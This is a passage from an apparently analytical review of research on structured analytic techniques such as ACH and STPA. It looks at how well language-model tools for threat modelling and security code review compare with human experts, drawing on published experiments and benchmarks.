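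Artner and colleagues ran a small pilot review to show how such an evaluation might work. They read 63 reports and looked for explicit signs of the techniques:

| Sample | Reports | Reports showing some use of a technique |
|---|---|---|
| CIA intelligence assessments, two weeks in July 2014 | 29 | 6 |
| National Intelligence Council products, July 2014 | 14 | 4 |
| Random sample from the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency, 2013 | 20 | 8 |

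The reports that used a technique generally considered a wider range of outcomes. The others tended to assume that current trends would continue, although many were incisive and useful.

This is encouraging for anyone who wants broader scenarios, but the evidence is limited. The reviewers could see which reports used a technique, and they rated the reports subjectively. Alternative scenarios were the most common technique in the sample, and reports containing them did better on "analysis of alternatives", as would be expected. Analysts may also have chosen the techniques for subjects that were already uncertain. The review did not check whether any of the reports' judgements were correct, and Artner and colleagues meant it to demonstrate a method, not to settle how well the techniques work.

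They found only a few relevant experiments, with mixed results. In one of two experiments that the Joint Military Intelligence College published in 2000, structured hypothesis testing markedly improved analysts' accuracy, but in the other it had little effect. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004) tested whether analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) reduces confirmation bias, the tendency to look for or interpret information in ways that support existing beliefs. ACH reduced the bias only among participants with no professional background in intelligence.

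In 2005, the psychologist Philip Tetlock described two other experiments in which developing scenarios made people's predictions less accurate. Heuer and Pherson replied that intelligence agencies do not use scenarios to make predictions. That is fair, but it means that expert scenarios cannot also serve as forecasts without separate evidence of how likely they are.

### Fifty analysts and four tribes

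Mandel and colleagues tested accuracy more directly. They recruited 50 British intelligence analysts who were about to take a training course. On average, the analysts were 28 years old and had been in the job for 14 months. Half, chosen at random, learned ACH first and then used its eight steps on a problem. The other half worked on the same problem however they liked and learned ACH afterwards.

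The analysts had to judge which of four tribes a person from an imaginary region belonged to. The tribes made up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of the population. The analysts read about 12 characteristics, such as being under 40 or speaking a certain language, and learned how common each was in each tribe and which ones the person had. The researchers told them that the person had taken a truth serum, so that they would not worry about deception. Using Bayes' theorem and treating the characteristics as independent within each tribe, the researchers calculated the correct probabilities as 8%, 15%, 46% and 31%.

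They measured each analyst's error as the average distance between the four estimates and the four correct probabilities:

error = (|y₁ − x₁| + |y₂ − x₂| + |y₃ − x₃| + |y₄ − x₄|) / 4.

| Result | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Average error (lower is better) | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Sum of the four probabilities (should be 1) | 1.77 | 1.54 |
| Correlation with the correct ranking of the tribes | 0.29 | 0.24 |
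| Correlation between ratings of the clues' usefulness and their actual usefulness | 0.68 | 0.17 |

The analysts without ACH had a slightly lower average error, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.14), so the experiment doesn't establish that ACH makes people less accurate. ACH also produced no visible benefit, even for ranking the hypotheses, which is its main purpose.

ACH did make analysts much better at recognising which clues were useful. But analysts who judged the clues well were more accurate about the tribes only in the group that didn't use ACH. Mandel and colleagues suspect that ACH draws analysts' attention to the evidence but gives them a poor rule for combining it. They had not predicted this result and say someone should try to reproduce it.

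Both groups did badly. The analysts beat chance, since random answers would have had an average error of 0.33. But writing 25% for every tribe without reading the problem would have given an error of 0.135, and copying the tribes' shares of the population while ignoring all 12 clues would have given an error of 0.095. On average, these professional analysts did worse than that last method, even though they had all the information they needed.

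A simple correction helped more than the training. The four possibilities exclude one another and cover every case, so their probabilities must add up to 1. If an analyst answers 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, the total is 1.2. The correction finds the nearest set of numbers that adds up to 1, here by subtracting 0.05 from each to get 0.15, 0.25, 0.35 and 0.25. Correcting all the analysts' answers reduced the average error by 35%, from 0.23 to 0.15. Averaging the corrected answers of all 50 analysts reduced the error further to 0.09, which is 61% below the original. Groups of three analysts achieved most of the benefit of averaging.

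The second improvement is less impressive than it sounds, because averaging reduced the error of randomly generated answers by a similar amount. The average of many random answers approaches 25% for each tribe, which is fairly close to the truth in this problem. Averaging also brought the analysts' ranking of the tribes closer to the correct one, which it did not do for random answers, so the group knew more than its typical member. Even so, after two statistical corrections, the 50 analysts' combined answer was about as accurate as copying the population figures. The study used only one problem, and the size of these gains could be quite different on another.

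Supporters of ACH can object that real intelligence problems rarely come with exact percentages or a complete list of hypotheses, and that analysts often work in groups, while the participants worked alone. Mandel and colleagues reply that they see no reason why a method that fails on an easy problem should succeed on a harder one. Their reply is persuasive about weighing evidence but less so about thinking of explanations, because the experiment supplied all four hypotheses. Of the open questions Artner and colleagues listed, the one that matters most for generating threat scenarios is whether structured techniques lead analysts to consider possibilities they would otherwise have missed.

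The analysts may also not have used ACH properly. *The "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses" in Intelligence Analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) examined the written work from the experiment and found that those trained in ACH did not follow all of its steps. It also found mixed evidence that ACH reduced confirmation bias. Even if misuse of the method explains the poor results, analysts with a deadline and no researcher present would probably not follow it more closely, since those in the experiment had just completed the training and were told to use all eight steps.

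### Testing ACH on the Iraq case

Martha Whitesmith used a more realistic problem. *The Efficacy of ACH in Mitigating Serial Position Effects and Confirmation Bias* (2020) describes her 2016 experiment, in which participants assessed a disguised version of the intelligence on Iraq's biological and nuclear weapons. That case had done much to bring the techniques into use. Some participants used the version of ACH that the British government was then teaching its intelligence staff.

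Whitesmith looked for confirmation bias and for serial position effects, in which the order of the information changes the conclusion. ACH had no statistically significant effect on how many people showed either bias. Whether participants found a piece of information credible depended most on whether they thought someone might be lying, a concern that the truth serum had removed from the tribes problem.

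This experiment was small and had only about a 45% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, so Whitesmith might have missed a modest benefit from ACH. Still, the results do not support the official claim that ACH overcomes these biases, and they are consistent with the results for professional analysts in Cheikes and colleagues' experiment.

In *Predicting Serial Position Effects*, Whitesmith also combined earlier studies of order effects and found no compelling evidence that these biases work differently in intelligence than in other fields. Findings from other fields are therefore relevant to an analyst who reads a long list of machine suggestions from top to bottom. The influence of order probably depends on the amount and type of information, whether people must rely on memory, and whether they are accountable for their judgements. If so, an agency might do more good by changing how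 analysts receive information than by giving them another matrix to fill in.

### Why a method against bias might not improve accuracy

*Restructuring Structured Analytic Techniques in Intelligence* (Chang, Berdini and colleagues, 2018) gives two reasons the techniques might fail. The first is that many biases have an opposite. People can be too confident or not confident enough, and can change their minds too slowly or too quickly. A technique that pushes in only one direction will help people with one bias and harm those with its opposite. For example, a course might warn analysts about overconfidence when their forecasts are already too cautious. This could plausibly happen, since Mandel and colleagues cite an earlier study in which analysts' strategic forecasts were underconfident and became more accurate when researchers made them more extreme.

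The other explanation is noise, or random variation in people's judgements of the same material. ACH divides one large judgement into many small ones, each still subjective. The tribes problem has four hypotheses and 12 pieces of evidence, so an analyst has to give 48 ratings. The guidance never defines "consistent", so interpretations can differ between analysts, or from day to day for the same analyst. Chang and colleagues argue that these variations accumulate through the stages of the method, while the finished matrix looks objective.

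Random errors partly cancel when ratings are added up, so more ratings don't necessarily make the result noisier. But the errors must be independent, and an analyst who misunderstands "consistent" will probably make the same mistake in every row. The scoring rule also discards every positive rating, which removes many of the ratings that could have balanced an error.

Niemoczynski (2025) makes a more basic objection in *Applying Epistemology to Analysis*, an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*. Heuer treated poor analysis as a psychological problem, to be fixed by protecting analysts from their own habits of thought. Niemoczynski argues that analysis should start from the rules of good reasoning because its purpose is to produce knowledge. An unbiased analyst could still draw an invalid conclusion. On this view, ACH encourages such a mistake by treating the explanation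 with the least evidence against it as the most likely, even though analysts may not have found the evidence that would refute it.

This is a good criticism of the scoring rule, and the tribes experiment gives it some support. Much of the analysts' error came from probabilities that added up to far more than 1, and learning to resist a favourite hypothesis does little to fix that. But psychology is still relevant, because people's tendency to give too much total probability to a list of separate possibilities is a psychological finding, and the correction that helped the analysts depends on knowing about it.

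Niemoczynski's proposed replacement is weaker than the criticism. Analysts would rate how well each hypothesis explains the evidence, from 1 to 5, and choose the one with the highest total. In an invented case about whether India is secretly testing nuclear weapons, they would choose "concealed testing", which scores 20 points against 15 for natural earthquakes and 11 for no testing, whereas ACH would lead them to choose the earthquakes. The example cannot show which method is better, because it has no correct answer and Niemoczynski supplied the ratings. Rewarding explanatory fit may also lead analysts to favour elaborate stories, for the same reason that Tversky and Kahneman's participants did. Finding no radioactive traces should count at least slightly against a nuclear test, but a hypothesis that includes concealment can also explain their absence.

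Niemoczynski proposes further research to test the new method, and also says that the paper by Dhami, Belton and Mandel is the only proper academic study of ACH. This overlooks Whitesmith's experiment and the accuracy results that Mandel and colleagues had published a year earlier.

### The case for structure

There are reasons besides accuracy to use a structured method. Heuer recommended ACH partly because it leaves an "audit trail" that shows what analysts considered and how they reached their conclusion. In the library's matrix, a colleague can see the −2 that ruled out the outsider and dispute it, but would have much less to dispute if the librarian had only announced that the software was at fault.

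Gustafson, in *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military*, defends the techniques on similar grounds. Even if they improve accuracy only modestly, or only in some circumstances, they make reasoning easier to examine and leave a record that an organisation can compare with later events, which gives analysts the feedback they need to improve. Gustafson also believes that the discipline reduces the risk of catastrophic misjudgement. That is plausible, but such misjudgements are rare, and none of the experiments described here could have detected a change in how often they happen.

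Using a structured technique also does not guarantee a clear record. Artner and colleagues found that reports using the techniques generally made their reasoning easier to follow, but most of the scenario reports in their random sample did not explain how the analysts had developed the scenarios, so a reader could not tell whether the scenarios came from a structured exercise or from one expert's intuition. The benefit Gustafson describes depends on analysts recording and publishing their reasoning, which they can also do without ACH.

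The most favourable research evidence comes from Stephen Coulthart's doctoral dissertation, *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*. Coulthart systematically reviewed 12 techniques, using a random sample of more than 2,000 studies, and found moderate to strong evidence for three of them: ACH, brainstorming and devil's advocacy, in which someone deliberately argues against the prevailing view.

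Mandel and colleagues reject a similar conclusion about ACH from a 2017 article by Coulthart. They point out that the available studies were small, often lacked a suitable comparison group and seldom measured accuracy. They are probably right about ACH, since the review could not have included the later experiments. Artner and colleagues also cite studies in which devil's advocacy did not lead people to re-examine their assumptions and sometimes made them more confident in their existing view.

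Coulthart's detailed findings may be more useful than the overall verdicts. Weighing the evidence seemed to matter more than looking for evidence against a hypothesis, which counts against ACH's scoring rule. Working face to face made people less creative, while conflict tended to improve analysis. A very small experiment, with 21 graduate students, supported the first two findings. Together, the findings suggest that team members should write scenarios separately before they meet, and then criticise one another's work.

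In Coulthart's survey of 80 analysts at one US agency, one in three said they had never used structured techniques. Analysts told Artner and colleagues that the techniques took too much time, but Coulthart found no statistically significant link between time pressure and use. Training and belief in the techniques' value were better predictors. A researcher who compares a language model with "expert analysis" therefore needs to say whether the experts followed a structured method, since readers can't infer this from the experts' job titles.

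### When the expert provides the correct answer

The tribes experiment shows how treating expert judgement as the truth can penalise a model for being right. If researchers had scored a program that solved the problem perfectly against the analysts who used ACH, it would have had an average error of 0.26. This is the same as the analysts' own error against the correct answer, because the distance between two sets of numbers is the same in either direction. A program that copied one analyst's answers, including the mistakes, would have had a perfect score against that analyst. This problem is separate from the one that arises when the experts' list is incomplete.

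The danger is greatest for probabilities. If an expert gives an attack a 30% chance in the next year and a model gives it 10%, the gap does not show which is more accurate. Researchers can reduce the problem by asking several experts to answer separately, checking that their probabilities are consistent and averaging them. They should also compare the results with a simple method, such as using the past rate of similar attacks as the forecast. A comparison of this kind showed that analysts did poorly on the tribes problem with or without ACH.

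Lists of possible threats are often easier to check. An engineer can inspect the library's website to see whether it records who creates an account, regardless of how the expert came up with the question. None of these experiments tested STRIDE or STPA, and the poor results for ACH don't show that a security expert's list is wrong. But those results do mean that a list can't be treated as an answer key just because an expert used a structured method to make it, so each entry still needs evidence that the threat exists.

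## Do language models find the threats that security experts find?

One of the most direct comparisons found that language models often miss threats that security experts find. Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues (2025), in *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools*, tested six tools that prompt a language model to list threats. They used two systems with biometric authentication, which identifies people by features such as faces or fingerprints. The tools produced 56 threat models, which the researchers scored against four baselines representing the work of novice and expert threat modellers.

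The machine-generated threats somewhat resembled those that people had listed, but the tools performed poorly overall, especially on expert-level threats. Such tools might still help a team of beginners that has no expert, but they could not replace one.

How a tool prompted its model, for example by giving it a role or several worked examples, mattered about as much as the model's reasoning ability. A newer model would therefore not necessarily make up for a badly designed tool. Still, the benchmark appeared in 2025 and tested models from that year or earlier, so its scores don't measure how good the latest tools are.

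The scores also depend on the researchers' software, which matches threats by their embeddings, so a tool may get no credit for a valid threat. An expert might write that an impostor registers a fingerprint under someone else's name, while a tool lists "weak identity checks at enrolment". Both describe the same flaw, but the software may treat them as different. An expert may also write one broad threat where a tool lists several narrow ones, none of which is similar enough to match by itself.

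Poor matching would probably lower the scores against every baseline, so it doesn't easily explain why the tools had particular trouble with expert threats. It could if experts use more specific terms than novices, because a model's generic wording would then be closer to the novices' entries. Someone would need to read a sample of the unmatched threats to find out.

*Beyond the Mandate* (2026) uses a fairer procedure. It compares STRIDE-GPT, an open-source tool, with a separate catalogue of threats to a protocol for payments by AI agents. An LLM judge can combine several of the tool's entries to match one threat in the catalogue. The researchers also sort the tool's unmatched entries into valid new threats, duplicates and threats that the system description does not support, so the tool can get credit for a threat that the catalogue lacks. The matching still relies on a language model's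 judgement.

### Flaws that developers planted

Known flaws are a firmer standard for checking a tool's results than an expert's opinion. *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* compares ThreMoLIA, the tool that retrieves documents for its model, with the Microsoft Threat Modeling Tool, which applies fixed rules to a diagram. ThreMoLIA used GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025. The test covered two training applications, with seven known flaws in AzureGoat and 63 in VulnBank, an imitation bank.

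| Application and input | ThreMoLIA | Microsoft's tool |
|---|---|---|
| AzureGoat, basic description | 7 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| VulnBank, basic description | 46 of 63 | 35 of 63 |
| VulnBank, with some project documents | 54 of 63 | not tested |
| VulnBank, with further documents | 52 of 63 | not tested |
| VulnBank, the two document-based lists combined | 58 of 63 | not tested |

Overall, the researchers report that ThreMoLIA covered 65 of 70 flaws (93%) and Microsoft's tool covered 39 (56%). The comparison favors ThreMoLIA because its score comes from the combined list, which took two prompts and extra documents and which the researchers chose for its high score. With only the basic description, ThreMoLIA covered 53 flaws (76%), still clearly more than Microsoft's tool.

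Part of ThreMoLIA's lead over Microsoft's tool comes from the age of the tool's rules. VulnBank has an AI customer-support service with ten known flaws. Microsoft's tool found none of them, while ThreMoLIA's best lists covered all ten. Of the other 53 flaws, ThreMoLIA covered 48 and Microsoft's tool 35. Microsoft's tool did find every flaw in session management, which keeps track of who has logged in, and every flaw in the code that runs in the user's browser. It seems to work well on familiar problems, and Microsoft could add rules for newer ones.

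This result is consistent with the biometric benchmark, because a fixed set of rules is easier to outperform than an expert. No expert produced a threat model of the two applications for comparison. The team that ran the test had also developed ThreMoLIA, and the scoring did not account for false positives.

There are good reasons to doubt that the result would carry over to a private system. Both applications are public, and GPT-5's training data may include their code or descriptions of their flaws. The researchers renamed the applications to reduce this risk, but a model could still recognise a familiar design. Developers also plant flaws to teach common mistakes, so the flaws tend to resemble textbook examples. Private systems have less familiar problems. For instance, a college might forbid librarians at one branch from editing accounts at another, and nobody could spot a violation without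 knowing the rule.

### Flaws in a company's own code

Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth*, tested models on private flaws from Airbnb's own systems. Outside researchers, security firms and Airbnb's engineers had reported the flaws, and the company had confirmed and repaired them. The models reviewed code, which differs from threat modelling a design because code contains details that a diagram leaves out. But the flaws were real ones that nobody had planted.

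In one test, a model reviewed the code change that had introduced a flaw. In the other, it searched the code as it stood just before the repair, starting from a given set of files. The prompts didn't reveal whether there was anything to find. GPT-5.5 then judged whether acting on the model's findings would have largely fixed the known flaw. These are the results before the researchers tried to improve the prompts, for three models from the first half of 2026:

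| Model | Flaws found in code changes | Flaws found in existing code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 21 of 40 (53%) | 30 of 49 (61%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 of 40 (33%) | 35 of 49 (71%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 of 40 (18%) | 18 of 49 (37%) |

The evidence for this ranking is weak. Only the gap between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 on code changes remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Each figure comes from a single run, and GPT-5.5 judged all the findings, including its own.

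The result in the first column is more impressive than it looks, because GPT-5.5 found about half of 40 flaws that had all entered Airbnb's code despite whatever checks the company used at the time. This suggests that a model can catch flaws that an existing process misses, but the study did not count false alarms, so it's unclear how many a reviewer would have had to read to find the real flaws.

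The second test may overstate what the models can do. The researchers kept only flaws that an LLM judge, after reading the original report, could identify in the code before the repair but not after it. This removed ambiguous cases, but probably also some flaws that language models find hard to recognise. In both tests, somebody had already found every flaw, so the results don't cover flaws that people and models both miss.

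Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri also found reasons for some of the failures in the records of what each model did. In 12 of the 40 code changes, Opus 4.7 opened no files. It tended to do this when the change was small, such as one new setting, although small changes often introduced permission flaws. The prompt for code changes also told the models to leave out doubtful findings, so they may have left some threats unreported because of the instructions rather than a lack of ability.

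In another case, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 read the same code, which let callers bypass a permission check. Sonnet described it only as an unconventional way to write the program. GPT-5.5 described a threat scenario with an actor, an action and a result: a stranger could use the code to act on behalf of any user.

Sonnet did better when it searched existing code. When it missed the flaw described in the report, it still listed an average of five other problems. In one case it reported missing permission checks in five functions related to the one that Airbnb had repaired. These may well be real flaws, but the scoring gave no credit for them. In three cases GPT-5.5 read the file that contained a well-known unsafe function and reported nothing.

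All three models consistently missed four kinds of flaw:

- errors in business rules, and ways to exhaust a system's resources
- outside software components with published flaws
- the exposure of data fields that the company treats as internal
- harmful input that passes through several services before it does damage

OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, which may be better at following data through a long chain of services. But even a very capable model can only guess which internal data fields are confidential, because nothing in the code shows it. An engineer who has worked at the company for years may know. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri suggest giving the models the company's data classifications and a list of known flaws in outside software, which would supply some of that knowledge.

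### Cloud designs and vehicles

*ACSE-Eval* (Munshi, Pathak and colleagues, 2025) returns to threat modelling itself and uses a much larger set of systems, with 100 designs for Amazon's cloud service. A security engineer produced each design with help from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a software engineer reviewed it. Two security engineers then worked together on the reference threat model. The project took more than 2,500 hours of expert work.

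The researchers tested six models, with versions dating from August 2024 to May 2025. Each model received the code that sets up the system. In some trials it also received a description of how the parts connect, three worked examples, or both. The main score was recall, which Munshi and colleagues calculated separately for several ways of classifying threats. GPT-4.1, from April 2025, had the highest score on all four classifications below when it received both kinds of help:

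| Classification | What it contains | Recall by GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | Six kinds of threat | 98.7% |
| OWASP Top 10 | Ten major kinds of web application risk | 90.0% |
| MITRE ATT&CK | A detailed catalogue of attackers' techniques | 49.9% |
| CWE | A detailed catalogue of software weaknesses | 39.1% |

GPT-4.1's near-perfect STRIDE score is weak evidence that it found the experts' threats. The scoring seems to compare the categories in the two threat models. If so, a language model could get a perfect score by naming all six categories without describing any real threat. A high score is harder to get this way on the detailed catalogues, where GPT-4.1 recalled half of the experts' entries or fewer.

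Those lower scores may be too harsh, however, because two engineers can reasonably assign different codes to the same threat. Without a score for a second pair of engineers working separately, it is hard to know how far 49.9% falls short of human performance. But the designs may also be easier than real ones. A language model helped create them, so they may be more conventional than a system that a company has patched and extended for a decade.

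Results changed quickly from one model to the next. Under the same conditions, a version of GPT-4o from August 2024 recalled 27.0% of the ATT&CK entries, just over half the share recalled by GPT-4.1, which came out eight months later. Providing more input didn't always improve results. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from October 2024, adding three examples to the code and the description of connections cut STRIDE recall from 57.6% to 19.6%.

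*GARAGE* (2026) tests somewhat later models on attacks against vehicles. Its reference set consists of hand-drawn attack graphs, which are diagrams of how an attacker's steps connect. Eight models tried each of four cases ten times. They could use information about attacks on other vehicles, but not on the vehicle in question. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT 5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Flash, all from late 2025, averaged 59 points out of 100. The open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, averaged 39. These scores can't be compared with the recall figures for cloud systems, but here too the models reproduced only part of the experts' work.

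### What the bank's experts accepted

Most of these tests measure how many known threats a model finds, but give little evidence of how many of its other threats are wrong. In the review of Auspex by Crossman and colleagues, by contrast, the bank's experts rejected 85 of the tool's 246 threats. But nobody compared the list with the experts' own threat models, so we don't know how many of their threats Auspex missed.

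The raters had already modelled the same systems by hand. They were volunteers from the bank where the tool's developers worked, so they may have been more sympathetic to the tool than other raters would be. But they rejected a third of its output, which suggests they were not simply deferring to it.

The reviewers agreed or strongly agreed that 142 of the threats (58%) were realistic. Ratings varied between systems and were lowest for a platform that supports other applications, whereas the developers had built Auspex mainly for single applications. Auspex worked only from a diagram of each system and used GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI introduced in late 2023. A more recent model with access to the code might have made fewer mistakes.

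### Putting threats into categories

Some studies set an easier task, giving the model a threat and asking it only to choose the STRIDE categories. In *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security*, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2025) tested five models from 2024 and early 2025 on six threats to 5G mobile networks. Average accuracy rose from 63% with a basic prompt to 71% when the models had examples and could search the internet.

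These figures are less impressive than they sound, because a program that never assigned any category would have been right 61% of the time. Six threats and six categories make 36 yes-or-no decisions, and the correct answer to 22 of them is "no".

Some of the models' errors are also debatable. In one threat, an attacker impersonates a component of the network. Every model labeled this spoofing, but the reference set lists it only as information disclosure. AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy think the models classified the threat from the network's point of view when they should have used the user's. But spoofing normally means impersonation, and the researchers acknowledge that other classifications may also be valid.

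More seriously, the models tended to overlook what an attack could lead to. They recognised that eavesdropping discloses information, but almost always missed that an attacker could use the intercepted traffic for spoofing and tampering. An analyst who relied on these labels might keep the messages secret but forget to check that they are genuine.

Models with extra training in telecommunications or cybersecurity did not consistently beat general models in *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy, 2026). The researchers gave the same six threats to eight small models built on Meta's Llama models from 2024. They used the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, and lowered it in proportion to a model's share of unusable answers. When each model gave its single most likely answer, the best score after this penalty was 69%. Choosing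 all six categories for every threat would have scored 56%. Results from models this small are weak evidence of what the largest ones can do.

In the Auspex review, Crossman and colleagues asked eight experts to correct the STRIDE labels that GPT-4 Turbo had assigned, and seven changed nothing. This looks odd given the mediocre scores. The labels may have been very good, since threats might be easier for a model to classify when it wrote them itself. It seems at least as likely that the experts accepted labels they would not have chosen on their own.

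### When readers cannot judge the answer

If experts sometimes accept what they are shown, people without their training may be more likely to do so. Adam Shostack, who published Microsoft's STRIDE chart and now teaches threat modelling, makes this objection in *Mansplaining your threat model, as a service*, on Shostack + Friends Blog. People tend to assume that someone who sounds confident has a reason to be, and language models nearly always sound confident. Their output is also tedious, so readers stop checking it carefully. Judging a threat model takes some skill in making one, so the teams that most need a tool may be the least able to notice its mistakes.

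The later post on Shostack + Friends Blog called a threat model by Claude just credible enough to convince a non-expert. It recommends that developers learn enough threat modelling to recognise a strange answer, even if they leave most of the work to a model.

The bank's experts rated 16 of Auspex's 85 false positives as realistic, so a threat can seem realistic to a specialist and still not apply to the system. The experts could reject those threats because they knew the systems. A developer with the same list and no experience of threat modelling would have had much less basis for rejecting them.

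Still, Shostack offers an argument and an example but no experiment. None of these studies tested whether non-experts are more likely to accept a poor threat model from a machine than an equally poor one from a confident colleague. A researcher could test this by giving developers lists that contain known false threats and varying who appears to have written them. Shostack also has a commercial interest in the subject because he sells training and advises IriusRisk, which makes threat-modelling tools.

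Shostack still accepts that language models might make products safer if the alternative is no threat modelling, or threat modelling by untrained people. But an organisation that builds its own tool needs a way to test it, because small changes in a prompt can greatly change the output. Shostack estimates that creating one such test, ACSE-Eval, took at least a year of one person's work, which is far more than a college library could put into checking the threat model for its login page.

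## Does following a structured method improve a language model's analysis?

There is no reason to assume that following an established expert method improves a language model's analysis, since analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) did not make professional analysts more accurate. Such methods are easy to apply because they are public and a model can fill in a large table in minutes. To test whether they help, researchers need to give a model the same material with and without the method. Much of the research on automated methods leaves this comparison out.

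### Fifteen models, with and without the techniques

In *Before the Action*, Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared language models' direct answers with their structured analysis on 988 cases from six fields. They took documents such as official accident reports and used a language model to remove the conclusions, so that a case about failing servers might keep the error logs but not the cause. Fifteen models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, then proposed hypotheses for an investigator to pursue. Each model did this both by answering directly and by choosing from a library of 12 intelligence techniques, including ACH and structured brainstorming, and using the results of each step in the next.

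An LLM judge compared the answers in pairs, and software turned its verdicts into ratings. The techniques raised Kimi K2.5's rating by 88 points and lowered Claude Opus 4.6's by 58. These changes are sizeable, since about 360 points separated the best and worst models when they answered directly. Nine models improved and six got worse, and the average change was almost exactly zero. Strong models were no more likely to benefit than weak ones.

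The results look less random when the fields are separated:

| Field | Hypotheses requested | Models that improved | Models that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident investigation | Several | 12 | 3 |
| Financial analysis | Several | 11 | 4 |
| Computer system failures | Several | 10 | 5 |
| Machine learning | One | 5 | 10 |
| Social science | One | 4 | 11 |
| Biomedical science | One | 2 | 13 |

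The techniques seem to help a model produce a range of explanations but hinder it when it has to choose one. The experiment wasn't designed to test this, and the fields differ in other ways too. Still, the result is mildly encouraging for threat modelling, which needs a range.

The techniques themselves may not explain the improvement, because they also gave each model extra rounds of work, and Zhong and colleagues did not test the models with the same number of unstructured rounds. The judge also scored qualities such as insight, breadth and use of the evidence, not whether the hypotheses included the real cause. Its ranking of the models closely matched that of human experts, but those experts worked in biomedicine, finance and social science, so nobody has compared its assessments of accidents with those of experts.

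### Ten documents about a terrorist plot

A much smaller study suggests a drawback to working step by step. In *What to Make Sense of in the Era of LLM?*, Li, Bonepalli and Mohanty gave GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, ten documents about a fictional terrorist plot. They either asked it directly for hypotheses or had it follow set steps and produce intermediate results. They compared both conditions with an earlier study of novices recruited online, who had divided the analysis among themselves in stages.

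| | GPT-4, asked outright | GPT-4, step by step | Novices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant facts covered | 6 | 9 | 17 |
| Facts covered in full detail | 0 | 5 | 17 |
| Hypotheses covered, out of 15 | 10 | 3 | 4 |
| Hypotheses covered in full detail | 6 | 3 | 4 |

The procedure made GPT-4's analysis follow the documents more closely but eliminated most of its hypotheses. The novices' work, which also came from a staged process, was similarly strong on facts and weak on hypotheses. Dividing the task into small pieces may make it harder for anyone to see how they fit together.

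This seems to conflict with the gains that Zhong and colleagues found on accidents, but their models could choose techniques meant to generate alternatives, while GPT-4 had to follow a fixed sequence. The study of the terrorist plot is also weak evidence by itself. It used one set of documents and one superseded model, and it did not count wrong hypotheses, so GPT-4 may have covered ten of the 15 partly by making many guesses. Li and colleagues suggest letting people gather the facts and a model combine them, but they did not test this.

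### An evidence matrix filled in by a model

Neither study isolates ACH. Aperstein, Remez and Apartsin, in *Evidence Matrix Reasoning*, propose a way to do so. Their system predicts events from news articles. A model lists indicators that would help to distinguish between the possible outcomes, rates how strongly each article shows each indicator, and rates how strongly each indicator supports or opposes each outcome. Software then calculates a score for every hypothesis h:

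Score(h) = Σᵢ Σⱼ dⱼ × Aᵢⱼ × Iⱼₕ.

Here Aᵢⱼ is how strongly article i shows indicator j, from 0 to 1, and Iⱼₕ is how strongly that indicator supports hypothesis h, from −1 to 1. The weight dⱼ is the variance of the indicator's ratings across the hypotheses. With two hypotheses, an indicator rated +1 for one and −1 for the other has a weight of 1, while an indicator rated +0.5 for both has a weight of 0 and so has no effect.

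This corrects one flaw in the original ACH scoring rule by counting evidence in favour of a hypothesis. It still leaves out how probable each hypothesis was before anyone read the articles.

The draft lists all its main results as pending, so it is unknown whether the system beats a direct answer, and the discussion of why the method "works" is premature. The estimated cost is about 20 times that of a direct answer for the basic version and 60 times for the full one.

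The planned test is still useful because it addresses a problem that affects many forecasting studies. The outcome matched the market's expectation in about 83% of the prediction-market questions, so a program that always agreed with the market would be right that often without reading any news. In a small pilot, two simple ways of prompting a model did no better. Aperstein and colleagues therefore plan to report their main results only for cases in which the expected outcome did not occur. They should give the other cases equal prominence, since a program that always predicted a surprise would get every surprising case right.

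### How STPA works

STPA, which researchers developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, starts from the observation that accidents can happen even when every part of a system works as designed. The parts may simply interact badly. An automatic door at the entrance to the college library is enough to show the four steps:

1. Define the losses and hazards. The losses are an injured visitor and stolen books. The hazards that could lead to them are a door that moves against a person and a door that stays open when the building is empty.
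2. Draw the control structure, a diagram of what gives commands and what feedback it receives. A small computer tells the door's motor to open or close, a motion sensor tells the computer when someone is near, and a porter sets the sensor's sensitivity.
3. Find the unsafe control actions by asking how each command could cause a hazard.
4. Write the loss scenarios, which explain why an unsafe control action might happen or why a safe command might fail.

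The third step uses a checklist of four types. For the command "close", the answers might be:

| Type | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| Not given | The computer does not close the door after the last visitor leaves. |
| Given when it causes a hazard | The computer closes the door while someone is standing in the doorway. |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The computer closes the door before a slow walker is clear of it. |
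| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The computer stops the motor before the door has latched. |

In one loss scenario for the second type, a visitor stops in the doorway to read a message. The sensor detects only movement, so the computer treats the doorway as empty. Nothing has broken, so a search for faulty parts would probably miss the problem. In another, the porter has turned down the sensor's sensitivity because the door kept opening in winter and the staff complained of the cold.

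The checklist makes the analysis thorough but long, and its length is the main reason for giving the work to a language model. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) calculate in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* that a system with only five components and 20 commands can produce 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios.

### What automated STPA has achieved

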